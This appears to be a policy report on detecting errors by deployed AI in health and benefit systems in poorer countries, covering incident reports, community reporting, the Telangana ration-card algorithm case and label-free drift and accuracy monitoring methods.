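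To find AI devices, the researchers started with products they knew and then looked through everything with a similar product code. They tried automated text analysis on the incident reports, but it was not accurate enough. A product can also have a different name in each country. A small ministry is unlikely to have staff who can repeat this work, so it would do better to require the manufacturer to disclose every incident report and safety notice for the product from every country.

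Recalls are easier to count than incidents. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 and found that 43 of them (4.8%) had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. A clinic that used a device on 50 people a day would have used it about 23,000 times in that time.

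The study tested whether devices with little clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. Devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52), so the data are compatible with no difference. Devices that appeared in CORE-MD, a tool for gathering safety reports, had about four times the recall rate of others, but this interval was also very wide (1.01 to 13.10). This is weak evidence that incident reports identify the riskier products, and the reports may themselves prompt recalls.

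The other 95% of devices are not necessarily safe. A recall happens only after someone notices a problem, and some of these devices had been on the market only briefly when the study ended.

### What inspectors found at manufacturers

Reporting rules depend on manufacturers looking for problems and acting on what they find. In 2023 and 2024, the Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate (IGJ) inspected 13 manufacturers, and none met the European requirements for post-market surveillance. These were mostly small and medium-sized companies that made low-risk devices, software or laboratory tests, and the inspectors did not choose them for their use of AI.

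IGJ's *Call to medical device manufacturers* (2024) reports that only a little more than half of the companies had a surveillance plan. All the companies gathered information from customers or other sources, but often without deciding what they wanted to know or how they would analyse it. Many thought that handling individual incidents quickly was enough, and did not look for trends across them. Few had decided in advance what number or kind of problems would make them act.

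The inspectorate also found that companies could meet the requirements when they prioritized them, as some showed at follow-up visits. *Navigating uncharted waters* (Potočnik and Fujs, 2025) reports that inspectors in Switzerland found inadequate surveillance documents at 19 of 27 makers of low-risk devices.

These findings show that manufacturers can monitor very poorly despite a legal duty to monitor, even under a regulator that receives plenty of reports, but they don't show how well the makers of higher-risk AI perform. IGJ's *Reporting incidents involving medical devices on time* puts the Dutch total at about 8,000 reports a year, 10% of them late. A buyer in a poorer country should therefore ask to see the manufacturer's surveillance plan, because European approval doesn't prove that a good one exists.

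### Reporting in India and Africa

India's Materiovigilance Programme collects reports about medical devices nationally, but Ong and colleagues list its database as closed to the public. The programme may well receive and investigate reports about AI, but a clinic in Bihar cannot look up whether a clinic in Kerala has had trouble with the same software.

South Africa's regulator publishes a list of companies that hold medical device licences, but the list doesn't give details of their individual products. Ong and colleagues found no public database of incidents in the country. Someone outside the regulator would struggle to find out which AI devices are sold there, let alone which have caused harm.

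The survey covers no low-income countries, and South Africa is the only African country in it. Rwanda, a low-income country, has looked abroad for help with oversight. In late 2025 it finalised an agreement to join an international network of regulators, according to HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

HealthAI, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, runs that network. It had ten members by July 2026: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Peru, the Philippines, Portugal, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Vietnam and Zambia. Rwanda was not yet on HealthAI's list. Members get training and technical advice, and they take part in a Global Early Warning System, through which they are meant to report harmful events involving AI to one another and coordinate their responses.

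The warning system could be very useful to a small regulator. If Brazil's regulator found that one version of an X-ray reader missed small lesions, Zambia's could check whether its own clinics used that version. But HealthAI appears to have published no alerts from the system so far. The programme of HealthAI's forum in London on 18 November 2026 included the trial launch of a public directory of AI health products and a workshop on monitoring AI in use, but no session on the warning system.

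The system may also have trouble getting the reports it needs. The United Kingdom and Portugal joined through their medical device regulators, but India joined through a research institute and the government's AI programme, so somebody would have to arrange for India's Materiovigilance Programme to pass on its reports. Even if every member shared everything, the network could warn only about errors that somebody in one of the ten countries had noticed.

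### The EU AI Act and harm outside Europe

Many clinics in Africa and Asia use software that is also sold in the European Union, where the AI Act places duties on the developers of high-risk systems. Potočnik and Fujs expect these systems to include most AI for radiology. Article 72 requires developers to monitor their products for as long as the products are in use, and Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents.

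In October 2025, Potočnik and Fujs noted that regulators had not yet decided how this monitoring should work in practice or appointed any body to audit companies against the Act. High-risk systems had a transition period of up to two years, and in November the European Commission proposed postponing the duties further.

Article 73 would do little for a patient in Uganda even if it were fully in force. As the EU adopted it in 2024, the article requires developers to report an incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred, so it does not specify where to report a missed case in Kampala. For AI that EU law already regulates as a medical device, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights and leaves other incidents to the device rules.

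Article 72 might help indirectly, because a developer that monitors its software in Europe could discover a fault in the model itself and correct it everywhere. The developer would be much less likely to discover a fault that appears only with older X-ray machines or in patients with advanced HIV, because its European data would include few of either.

### Tools that device law does not cover

WHO defines software as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. A general chatbot usually falls outside this definition because its maker offers it for almost any purpose. The Nigerian health workers in the study by Munnee and colleagues answered patients with help from ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI did not sell as a medical device. If the chatbot had suggested a dangerous dose, device law would not have required OpenAI to report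 it.

The same language model could fall under medical device law in another product. If a company builds an app on the model and claims that the app can tell pregnant women whether their bleeding is an emergency, many regulators would probably treat the app as a device. Developers therefore have some reason to describe their products as sources of general information, even when they know people use them to decide whether to see a doctor.

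Some tools made for clinicians also fall outside device regulation. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exclusion, so a TB screening tool would be a device, while an assistant that suggests diagnoses to a nurse might not be. The rules may also be unclear for a ministry that builds its own tool, since WHO notes that countries have different rules for devices developed in-house.

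Algorithms that decide who receives benefits have no medical purpose, so device regulators don't receive reports about them. People who are wrongly refused benefits have to rely on complaints and appeals.

### When incident reports are worth collecting

Incident reports cost less than any method that involves testing patients, and they can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. Two reports in MAUDE describe failures of WAVE, a system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, to send emergency alerts to the right people. Two reports are too few for statistical analysis, but they showed that the fault existed and could kill someone. An evaluator who measured only the accuracy of the system's readings could easily have missed it.

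Reports work best for failures that staff can see. A nurse will notice if the software stops working, gives two patients each other's results or clears an X-ray with an obvious cavity in the lung. Many of the reported errors with the Biomérieux system seem to come from gaps in the reference library it uses to identify microbes, which is the sort of problem a manufacturer can fix.

The strongest argument against relying on reports is that a ministry may expand a programme because a year passed without any, although a lack of reports puts no upper limit on the error rate. Reports will also come mostly from clinics with alert, well-trained staff, so the clinics most in need of help may appear to have the fewest problems. Writing and investigating reports takes time as well. WHO acknowledges that primary care staff have little time for feedback, and a regulator with three employees cannot investigate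 hundreds of vague complaints.

A reporting system is worth having because it takes so few resources, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of accuracy. A deployer can set one up for any AI tool, whether or not the tool is legally a medical device. A one-page form can record the date, the clinic, the machine, the software version, what the AI advised and why someone thinks it was wrong. Such reports would be better than the American records, which never give the location.

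The contract should require the developer to answer each report by a set deadline and to state every month how many times each clinic used the software. The deployer should also decide in advance what will trigger further action. For example, it might have an expert re-read 100 recent X-rays from a clinic after any report of a death, or after two reports of missed cases in one month. If a clinic used the software 2,000 times in a year and sent no reports, someone should call to ask whether the staff know about the reporting form.

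## Reports from patients, health workers and communities

Patients and their families see what happens after a consultation ends, so they often notice harm that no manufacturer or regulator hears about. Community reporting collects observations from them and from nurses, community health workers and local organisations. To report an AI error, a person has to know that an AI was involved, that its result was wrong, and where to complain.

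A deployer can easily add a line to the result slip saying that software read the X-ray, with a phone number for reporting problems. Patients have a much harder time knowing whether the result was wrong. If TB software wrongly clears a man and his cough worsens three months later, he may blame a new infection. A family whose food ration stops, however, notices at once. Community reporting therefore works best for errors that take away something people expected to get.

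Health workers are better placed to spot a medical error, but many don't know where to report one. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a harmful drug reaction, even though reporting systems for drugs are far older than any for AI.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

Those drug systems provide the best evidence on how much voluntary reporting misses. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions researchers found through intensive data collection with those that had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions found had not been reported, and the figure ranged from 82% to 98% across the middle half of the studies.

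Even serious reactions mostly went unreported. In 19 studies of serious reactions to specific drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada's monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of the 674 episodes over six years.

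There are few good recent estimates of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of reactions are reported.

If people reported 6% of an AI's errors, about 50 errors would have to occur for the deployer to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. At that rate, the 132 possible undetected TB cases in the Ugandan programme would produce about eight reports. The real number of reports would probably be lower, because a missed case is harder to notice than a rash after a new pill.

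Sometimes people report harm, but an office fails to pass the reports on. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, searched the registers of health facilities and the municipal health office in Ho, Ghana, for 2015 to 2019. About 97% of the suspected reactions they found had never been reported to the national centre. Of the roughly 1,190 missing reports, 1,188 had reached the municipal office, which did not forward them. These came from public health programmes such as school deworming. A clerk forwarding the files could have fixed nearly the whole problem, whereas encouraging nurses to report more would have achieved almost nothing. A deployer should therefore send a few test reports through its own system and see where they end up.

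Making reporting easier helps somewhat. Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*, randomised health facilities that treat people with HIV and analysed 367 of them. Pharmacists trained staff in both groups to report drug reactions and sent them reminders for six months, but only one group learned to use a reporting app. Over a median follow-up of about three years, that group sent 1.73 times as many reports as the other (95% interval 1.26 to 2.37). For serious reactions the ratio was 1.22, with an interval (0.83 to 1.78) consistent with no effect.

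More than half of the facilities (205 of 367) sent no reports in that time. Many of the serious reports also omitted the date the reaction began or what happened to the patient. If 6% of errors were reported at the start, an improvement of this size would still leave about 90% unreported.

### Who the global drug database hears from

WHO's database of suspected adverse reactions to medicines and vaccines, VigiBase, held more than 40 million reports at the end of 2024. Few of them come from the poorest countries. *The Burden of Adverse Drug Reactions in Africa* examined reports on 54 medicines and found that Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, had sent 1.02% of the reports. *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dhakal, 2025) found that the group of countries lowest on a development index adjusted for inequality sent about 3.6% of reports from 2010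 to 2022, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines.

Patients also send a smaller share of the reports there. Where the type of reporter was known, consumers sent 14% of reports in the lowest group and 47% in the highest. But African patients may still be willing to report. *Evaluation of pharmacovigilance systems for reporting medication errors in Africa* found that patients or consumers had sent 41% of the reports about mistakes with medicines, such as a wrong dose, although there were only 4,205 such reports in total from 15 countries over 21 years.

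Collecting more reports is useful only if someone analyses them. For *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* (2025), Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues interviewed and surveyed drug safety staff. They concluded that many countries now collect reports but leave a considerable share unanalysed. One respondent said that the capacity existed but the "logistics and procedures are missing". An AI reporting scheme that relied on the same offices would have the same problem.

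### Choosing a channel

Each way of collecting reports reaches some people and picks up some kinds of error better than others. The table shows the likely pattern, which will vary from place to place.

| Channel | Main cost | Who it reaches | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Staff who speak the local languages | Anyone with a phone and time to wait | Confident callers and urgent problems |
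| Text message | Message fees, and staff to call back | People who have a phone and can write | Younger, literate users, and reports too short to trace |
| Community health worker | Training and time for home visits | Households on the worker's round, with or without a phone | Patients may not criticise the worker's own clinic |
| Local monitors | Wages, training and travel | People in the clinics or villages they visit | Problems that a visitor can see or a patient can describe |
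| Public hearing | A venue, organisers and an official who can act | People free to travel and willing to speak in public | Shared losses, rarely private illnesses |

Community health workers are probably the best source of reports on missed cases, because they can visit someone who has stopped coming to the clinic and ask about a persistent cough. But these workers are often unpaid or badly paid, so the deployer should pay for the extra visits.

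Public hearings suit decisions about benefits because neighbours can confirm, for example, that a family has no car, and officials have to answer in front of them. They would be a poor way to find errors in HIV care, since few people would describe their illness to the whole village.

A hotline will also receive many complaints about queues, rude staff and medicine shortages. The person answering can separate these from reports of possible errors by asking what the clinic told the patient and what happened afterwards. The hotline should still pass the other complaints to the clinic, because callers who get no help with a missing medicine are unlikely to ring again about a wrong X-ray result.

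Ghana already lets patients report drug reactions by text message or through the Med Safety app. A ministry with such a system could add a question about whether software helped with the diagnosis or advice, which would be quicker than setting up a separate channel for AI.

### Community monitoring of HIV clinics

South Africa's Ritshidze programme is a more active form of community reporting. Organisations of people living with HIV run it, and their trained monitors regularly visit several hundred public clinics. The monitors observe conditions and interview patients and managers about matters such as waiting times, medicine shortages and how staff treat patients. They then take the results to the officials responsible.

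The monitors don't wait for complaints, and they return to the same clinics, so they can check whether promised repairs were made. They also belong to organisations that can keep pressing a manager who ignores an individual patient. A deployer could copy all of this for an AI tool.

However, Ritshidze's results mostly concern better service, not the detection of wrong diagnoses. Patients can report how long they waited but can't tell when software has missed a shadow on a lung. Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness. In the Kenyan trial of an AI decision aid, patients were about equally satisfied with and without the AI. A fall in waiting times after monitoring begins may also have another cause, such as new staff, unless similar clinics without monitors show no such fall.

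Monitors could still detect several AI problems by asking whether the software was working that day, whether patients knew that it had read their X-rays, and whether anyone had returned sicker after it cleared them. The last question would reveal only patients with missed disease who came back to the same clinic. Monitors also need a written right of entry, because a manager who dislikes their findings might otherwise refuse to let them in.

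### The cancelled ration cards in Telangana

In a well-documented case from Telangana, an Indian state of more than 30 million people, those harmed by an algorithm's errors brought them to light. Poor households there hold cards that entitle them to subsidised food. Officials used to check eligibility through home visits and documents, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). In 2016 the state began introducing Samagra Vedika, software that combines as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident.

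Those databases spell names differently and often share no ID number. Amnesty International (2024) explains that the software uses entity resolution, a technique for finding records that belong to the same person:

1. It cleans the records and discards pairs that clearly don't match.
2. It compares details such as name, address and date of birth, and uses machine learning to estimate how likely each remaining pair is to be the same person.
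3. It groups the records that it judges to belong to one person.

If the combined profile breaks a rule, for example because it includes a car, the software tags the household as ineligible. Officials could overrule this if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often accepted the software's result.

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, lost her card in 2016. The state took four years to consider her renewal application and rejected it in 2021 because the family supposedly owned a car. The software had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

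A local non-profit, ASEEM, helped Bee find the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials then accepted that the algorithm was wrong but refused the card, now claiming the family's income was too high. Bee was still waiting in January 2024.

#### From complaints to a court order

Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The software can't account for the whole total, because the period begins before it was introduced. S. Q. Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, found many needy families whom the state had wrongly recorded as car owners, property-tax payers or government employees. Masood challenged the cancellations in the state's High Court, which dismissed the case in March 2021 on the ground that the pandemic lockdown had ended.

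India's Supreme Court took a different view. The News Minute reported that the judges questioned the state about cancelling cards based on a computer algorithm that used 17 parameters. The court's order of 27 April, *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), required the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field and to consider cardholders' requests without undue delay.

The latest public figures on the re-verification go up to July 2022:

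| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cards cancelled | About 1.9 million |
| Applications for re-verification | 491,899 |
| Applications processed | 205,734 |
| Applications approved | 15,471 |

Of the applications processed, 7.5% were approved. If the remaining applications had the same approval rate, about 37,000 families would get their cards back. The error rate for all 1.9 million cards could be higher or lower than 7.5%, because no one applied to recover roughly three-quarters of them. Families with a good case had more reason to apply, which would make the error rate lower among those who didn't. But the poorest families may not have heard about the process or may have given up, which would make it higher.

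Approval is also an imperfect test of whether the original decision was correct. Some families may have become poorer since 2016, and officials who trusted the software may have turned down other families who qualified.

Defending the system, the head of the state's IT department told South First that the algorithm filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. Even if correct, this figure is only the share of ineligible applicants the system catches, which would be 100% if it rejected everyone. The state had also claimed that fewer than 5% of cases involved a house or vehicle tagged to the wrong person, and that it had corrected most of those errors.

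Outsiders could not check these claims by examining the software, because the state refused to release the source code, saying that the developer, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it. Amnesty International abandoned a technical audit because it could not get access. The families' complaints and the court order were therefore much more informative than any outside study of the code.

#### Why these families noticed

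A family that gets cheap rice every month notices immediately when it stops. Bee had paid one rupee a kilogram, compared with about 40 at the market. The family has a reason to complain every month the loss continues, and it can tell whether a record saying it owns a car is wrong. A patient whom software wrongly clears sees no loss and can't check the result at home.

The families noticed the harm much sooner than its cause, though. Bee learned about the car she supposedly owned only in 2021, five years after losing her card. If the first notice had named the car and its registration number, she could have challenged the match at once. Telling people why they were refused is therefore a way to detect errors.

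Other Indian benefit systems have made errors that people could easily recognise. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, found that thousands of people in Haryana lost their pensions because a database wrongly listed them as dead. But the 142,086 rejected applicants in Telangana probably had a harder time recognising errors than the families whose cards the state cancelled, because the applicants had no existing benefit to lose.

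The case also shows the risk of relying on complaints. Getting the cancelled cards checked took about six years and involved a non-profit organisation, a lawyer and the country's highest court. Telangana later issued more than 560,000 new ration cards in a single phase and, according to South First, used the same technology to do so.

In November 2026, Andhrajyothy's *Centre Plans Nationwide Crackdown on Ineligible Ration Card Holders* (2026) reported that India's central government was preparing to remove ineligible cardholders nationwide, after finding car owners and government employees among those receiving free food. If officials identify these people by matching databases, they could repeat Telangana's errors on a larger scale unless they check each match before stopping the food.

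### What collections of news reports leave out

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI around the world. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both rely heavily on news reports, so an error usually appears in them only after a journalist has reported it.

This favours countries with many reporters, languages that the collectors can read, and products from famous companies. Andhrajyothy's article is in Telugu apart from an English title and keywords, so a collector who can't read Telugu would learn little from it. Most clinics in rural Uganda or Bihar have no reporter nearby, and a missed TB case isn't newsworthy unless somebody connects it to the software.

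News reports also come late. The cancellations in Telangana had gone on for years before the Supreme Court hearing made headlines in 2022. Reporters spent a year, with outside funding, on the fuller account published in January 2024. A ministry that searched an incident collection in 2019, before buying similar software, would probably have found no warning.

The totals also don't allow a fair comparison between countries, because a collection might count the Telangana case, which affected at least 15,471 households, as one incident and a single embarrassing chatbot reply as another. Like reports to regulators, such collections help people learn what can go wrong but can't show how often it does.

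Official schemes could fill some of the gaps. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommended a national database of AI incidents. HealthAI's early warning system works between countries, so a patient would still need a local office to report to.

### When only some people click

Some AI products include a button for clinicians to report whether they agree with each result. The 16 European and US radiologists in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* had mixed experiences with such feedback. One called it "alert reporting" rather than monitoring, because not everyone clicks, and those who do often click on the errors and skip the correct results. Another said that having to click on every image defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

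The clicks can give a misleading error rate. Suppose software reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 50 wrong. Radiologists click "disagree" on 40% of the errors, which makes 20 clicks, and "agree" on 2% of the 950 correct results, which makes 19. Errors make up 51% of the clicked results, although the true error rate is 5%. If the radiologists are too busy to click, the software appears to have no errors.

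Clicks can still reveal individual mistakes worth investigating. Some hospitals let radiologists save doubtful cases in a separate folder or scan a QR code that opens a short form. Local AI leads, who have time set aside for this, review the cases. One participant wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event" because without one it is unclear what to report or to whom.

These radiologists could read the image themselves, which staff at most clinics in poor countries can't do. A nurse who can't read an X-ray has no basis for clicking either button.

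### A design that counts the people it asks

A deployer can avoid much of this bias by asking every person in a random sample instead of waiting for complaints. It should tell everyone beforehand that an AI was used and what it decided, and keep a phone line open for people outside the sample.

In Telangana, a small random sample could have given a useful estimate of how many ration cards were wrongly cancelled. If officials had visited 400 randomly chosen households whose cards the state had cancelled, and found that 30 of them (7.5%) qualified, the error rate for all 1.9 million cancelled cards would probably have been between about 5% and 10%, or roughly 95,000 to 190,000 cards. A team visiting ten households a day would have finished in 40 working days. Those visits would have given a better estimate of the overall error rate than the 205,734 applications the state processed, because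 the sample would have included families that never applied. However, the officials would have had to check eligibility independently of the software, or they might have confirmed its mistakes.

For a TB programme, a telephone survey could work as follows:

1. Each week, choose some of the people whom the software cleared, using a random number list.
2. After three months, call each one and ask whether they still have a cough, have lost weight, or have had a TB diagnosis elsewhere.
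3. Offer a sputum test to anyone with symptoms.
4. Record how many people the callers tried to reach, how many answered, and how many reported a problem.
5. Send a community health worker to some of those who did not answer.

This survey can detect only large failures. Suppose callers try 1,000 people, 700 answer, and none has had a TB diagnosis. If only 30% of missed cases would have been diagnosed by then, the rule of three implies that the rate of TB among cleared people could still be as high as about 1.4%, far above the 0.1% to 0.3% assumed for the lowest scorers in Uganda. The sputum tests in step 3 would make the survey more sensitive, but would still miss people who have TB without symptoms.

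The programme can't assume that the 300 people who did not answer are healthy, since some may be too ill to take a call or may have died. If a relative reports a death, the programme can arrange a verbal autopsy.

The survey also has to be safe for the people who answer. A patient who criticises a clinic will probably need its help again, and a nurse who criticises an expensive project may fear for her job, so someone from outside the clinic should make the calls. If reports were fully anonymous, no one could find the AI output in question. Instead, the interviewer can give each report a code and keep the names in a separate file that the clinic and developer can't open.

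Interviewers and health workers need payment for their time. The deployer should pay for each completed interview, whether or not it finds an error, because paying for each error found would encourage people to invent errors.

Finally, people who report problems need to hear what came of their reports. One of the radiologists had found that colleagues keep reporting if they get regular feedback and otherwise return to their old routine. A clinic could post a monthly notice with the number of people the callers asked, the number who reported a problem and what the programme changed. It should also reply individually to everyone who reported an error, even if only to say that the investigation has not finished.

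## Watching inputs and outputs when outcomes are unknown

An AI tool can log every image or question it receives and every answer it gives. A deployer can search that log for signs of trouble without knowing what happened to the patients. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, recommends monitoring the AI's predicted risks, confidence and inputs when the correct answers are not yet available. Researchers call this label-free monitoring, since a "label" in machine learning is the correct answer for a case.

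### Simple counts

A supervisor can start with four numbers for each clinic, device and software version.

| Count | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | More illness, a lower threshold, or false alarms from a new machine or software version | Less illness, a higher threshold, or more missed cases |
| Share of unusable images | A faulty camera, bad lighting or untrained staff | Better technique, or staff who delete bad images before uploading them |
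| Share of advice overridden | Worse advice, or new staff who distrust the tool | Better advice, or staff who have stopped checking it |
| Days without use | Broken equipment, power cuts, or staff who have given up on the tool | Repairs or better training |

Suppose a clinic in an eye-screening programme takes 100 photographs a week, and the software normally rejects 20% of them as unreadable, roughly the rate seen in Thailand. One week, it rejects 40. Chance alone would usually keep the number between 12 and 28, so the supervisor looks at the log and sees that 30 of the 40 came from one of the clinic's two cameras. A nurse checks that camera and finds that its flash is failing.

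The programme's total would not have revealed the fault, because it rose only from 400 rejections to 420 out of 2,000, well within its normal variation. *TRIAGE* likewise warns that a stable total can hide a change in one group of patients. But a small clinic with 20 photographs a week, instead of 100, could have seven or eight rejections by chance, so a supervisor might need several weeks to be sure of a fault.

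The share of people flagged is useful for detecting extra false alarms but almost useless for detecting missed cases. Suppose 1% of the people screened have TB, and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 10.8% of people. If specificity falls to 80%, the share flagged nearly doubles to 20.7%, and the laboratory will probably complain about the extra tests before the supervisor checks the log. If sensitivity falls to 80% instead, the software misses twice as many TB patients, but the share flagged drops only to 10.7%. The programme would need about 1.5 million X-rays from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that drop from random variation.

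For benefit decisions, the supervisor should also count the reasons for refusal. In Telangana, a monthly count of households refused for owning a car might have jumped when the software began matching names to vehicle records. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, extends this idea by comparing how much each input contributes to a model's predictions before and after deployment. In the thesis's experiments, this comparison was more sensitive to changes in the model's behaviour than comparing the data alone.

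### Comparing new cases with old ones

A two-sample test measures how much a recent batch of cases differs from a baseline batch, and whether chance could explain the difference. One version works like this:

1. The monitoring team collects baseline images, for example from the study that showed the software was accurate, and recent images from the clinics.
2. It trains a small model on some of the images to tell the two batches apart. The model needs to know which batch each image came from, but not who was ill.
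3. It tries the model on the remaining images. If the batches are alike, the model should do no better than guessing.
4. It raises an alarm if the model does better than guessing would in 95% of cases. When nothing has changed, this rule produces a false alarm in 5% of tests.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tried this test and two others on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. They simulated changes by filling the recent batch with one kind of image or patient. All three tests had false alarm rates close to the intended 5%, and the test described above detected the most changes.

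| Recent batch contains only | Images needed in each batch | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images too poor to read | About 150 | 100% |
| Readable images of the lowest quality | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 1,000 | 100% |
| Women | More than 30,000 | 79% |

The test is therefore well suited to finding a broken camera. But these changes were extreme. The detection rate fell when the researchers added only some extra low-quality images.

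An alarm also does not show that patients are worse off. When the recent batch contained only patients with other eye diseases, the test detected the change every time, yet the software was better at finding diabetic retinopathy that needed referral in those patients (82% sensitivity) than in the rest (58%). Its sensitivity on the lowest-quality readable images was 66%, the same as on the whole test set. Other differences were dangerous, since sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups. A deployer has to investigate each alarm to find out whether the change is harmful.

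In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) report a similar result from 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a hospital group in Ontario, Canada, before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their test detected the first wave after a delay, but the AI's overall accuracy at recognising 14 conditions hardly changed. The researchers recommend measuring accuracy again when such a test raises an alarm, which avoids paying experts to measure it continuously.

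Sample size mattered a great deal. When Kore and colleagues gradually added male patients, a batch of 500 images never produced an alarm, and a batch of 4,000 did so only after a 40% increase. A clinic that takes 20 X-rays a day would need 200 working days to collect 4,000.

Some tests compare the AI's outputs instead of its inputs, so clinics don't have to send images anywhere. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used such a test on the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Their AI predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers replayed past records as if the AI had been in use, so no doctor acted on its predictions.

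The test detected changes in patients' ages, a move from community hospitals to academic ones, and arrivals from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. Those changes mattered because the AI became less accurate for several groups, including patients with lung disease. The test did not detect a difference between the sexes or two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive heart test. It found no change for the pandemic as a whole, but when the researchers looked at 14 days at a time, it found one in April 2020.

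This study shows that the method can work on ordinary hospital records, but the main article gives no overall detection or false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how reliably the method works. The study also reports that retraining the AI after each alarm raised its AUROC, a measure of accuracy, by 0.44. That figure is probably a misprint, because a gain that large would take a model from close to guessing (0.5) to close to perfect (1).

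### Estimating accuracy from the AI's confidence

Many AI tools attach a probability to each answer. If those probabilities are trustworthy, their average is an estimate of the tool's accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_M) / M

Here M is the number of cases and each q is the AI's confidence in the answer it gave. If the AI is 95% sure of one answer, 90% sure of another and 70% sure of a third, its estimated accuracy is 85%.

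The estimate is right only if the AI is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Modern neural networks are usually overconfident, so developers adjust the confidence on cases with known answers until its average equals the true accuracy, then apply the same adjustment to new cases.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a tool called MOVAL. It adjusts the model's confidence separately for each possible answer, because models tend to be overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. The researchers tested MOVAL on six tasks and 6,572 sets of test conditions, mostly involving changes in how the images were produced. In real-world classification tasks, its estimates had 43% less error than those from earlier methods.

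MOVAL can also estimate sensitivity, which is much more useful than accuracy for a rare disease. If 1% of people have TB, software that clears everyone is 99% accurate. But a sensitivity estimate depends on very small probabilities. Suppose software flags 1,000 of 10,000 people and gives them an average TB risk of 5%, which implies 50 cases. If it gives the other 9,000 an average risk of 0.1%, that implies 9 missed cases, and the estimated sensitivity is 85%. If their true average risk is 0.3%, there are 27 missed cases, and sensitivity is only 65%. The adjustment would have to be correct to within a fraction of a percentage point, in a population where nobody has checked it.

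Calibration often fails in that situation. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two models to recognise a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, then tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. The models' scores on a measure of accuracy like the one used in Toronto fell by 7 to 13 points out of 100. An adjustment fitted on the original data did little or nothing to improve calibration at the new site, and it made the models *more* confident in their wrong answers in all four combinations of model and condition. The researchers had only 202 images to fit the adjustment, so a larger set might have worked better, but more images from the original hospital cannot show how the models will behave in the new one.

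*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes the main remedy, which is to give more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. This helps if the clinic has a different mix of patients but a given X-ray still implies the same risk of disease. If the same X-ray now implies a different risk, the reweighted estimate will be wrong too.

### Watching models disagree

Several models trained on the same data will mostly agree about familiar cases, but often disagree about unfamiliar ones. A rise in disagreement can therefore be a warning that the AI is making more mistakes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea:

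1. **Train.** The developer builds the AI so that it can produce many slightly different versions of its answers, all plausible given the training data.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer repeatedly draws small batches of ordinary cases. For each batch, it records how often the version that differs most from the AI's main answers disagrees with them.
3. **Deploy.** The monitor calculates the same figure for each new batch. It raises an alarm if the figure is higher than in, say, 90% of the ordinary batches, which sets the false-alarm rate at about 10%.

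The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where they knew the AI had become less accurate. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A new set of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph node slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

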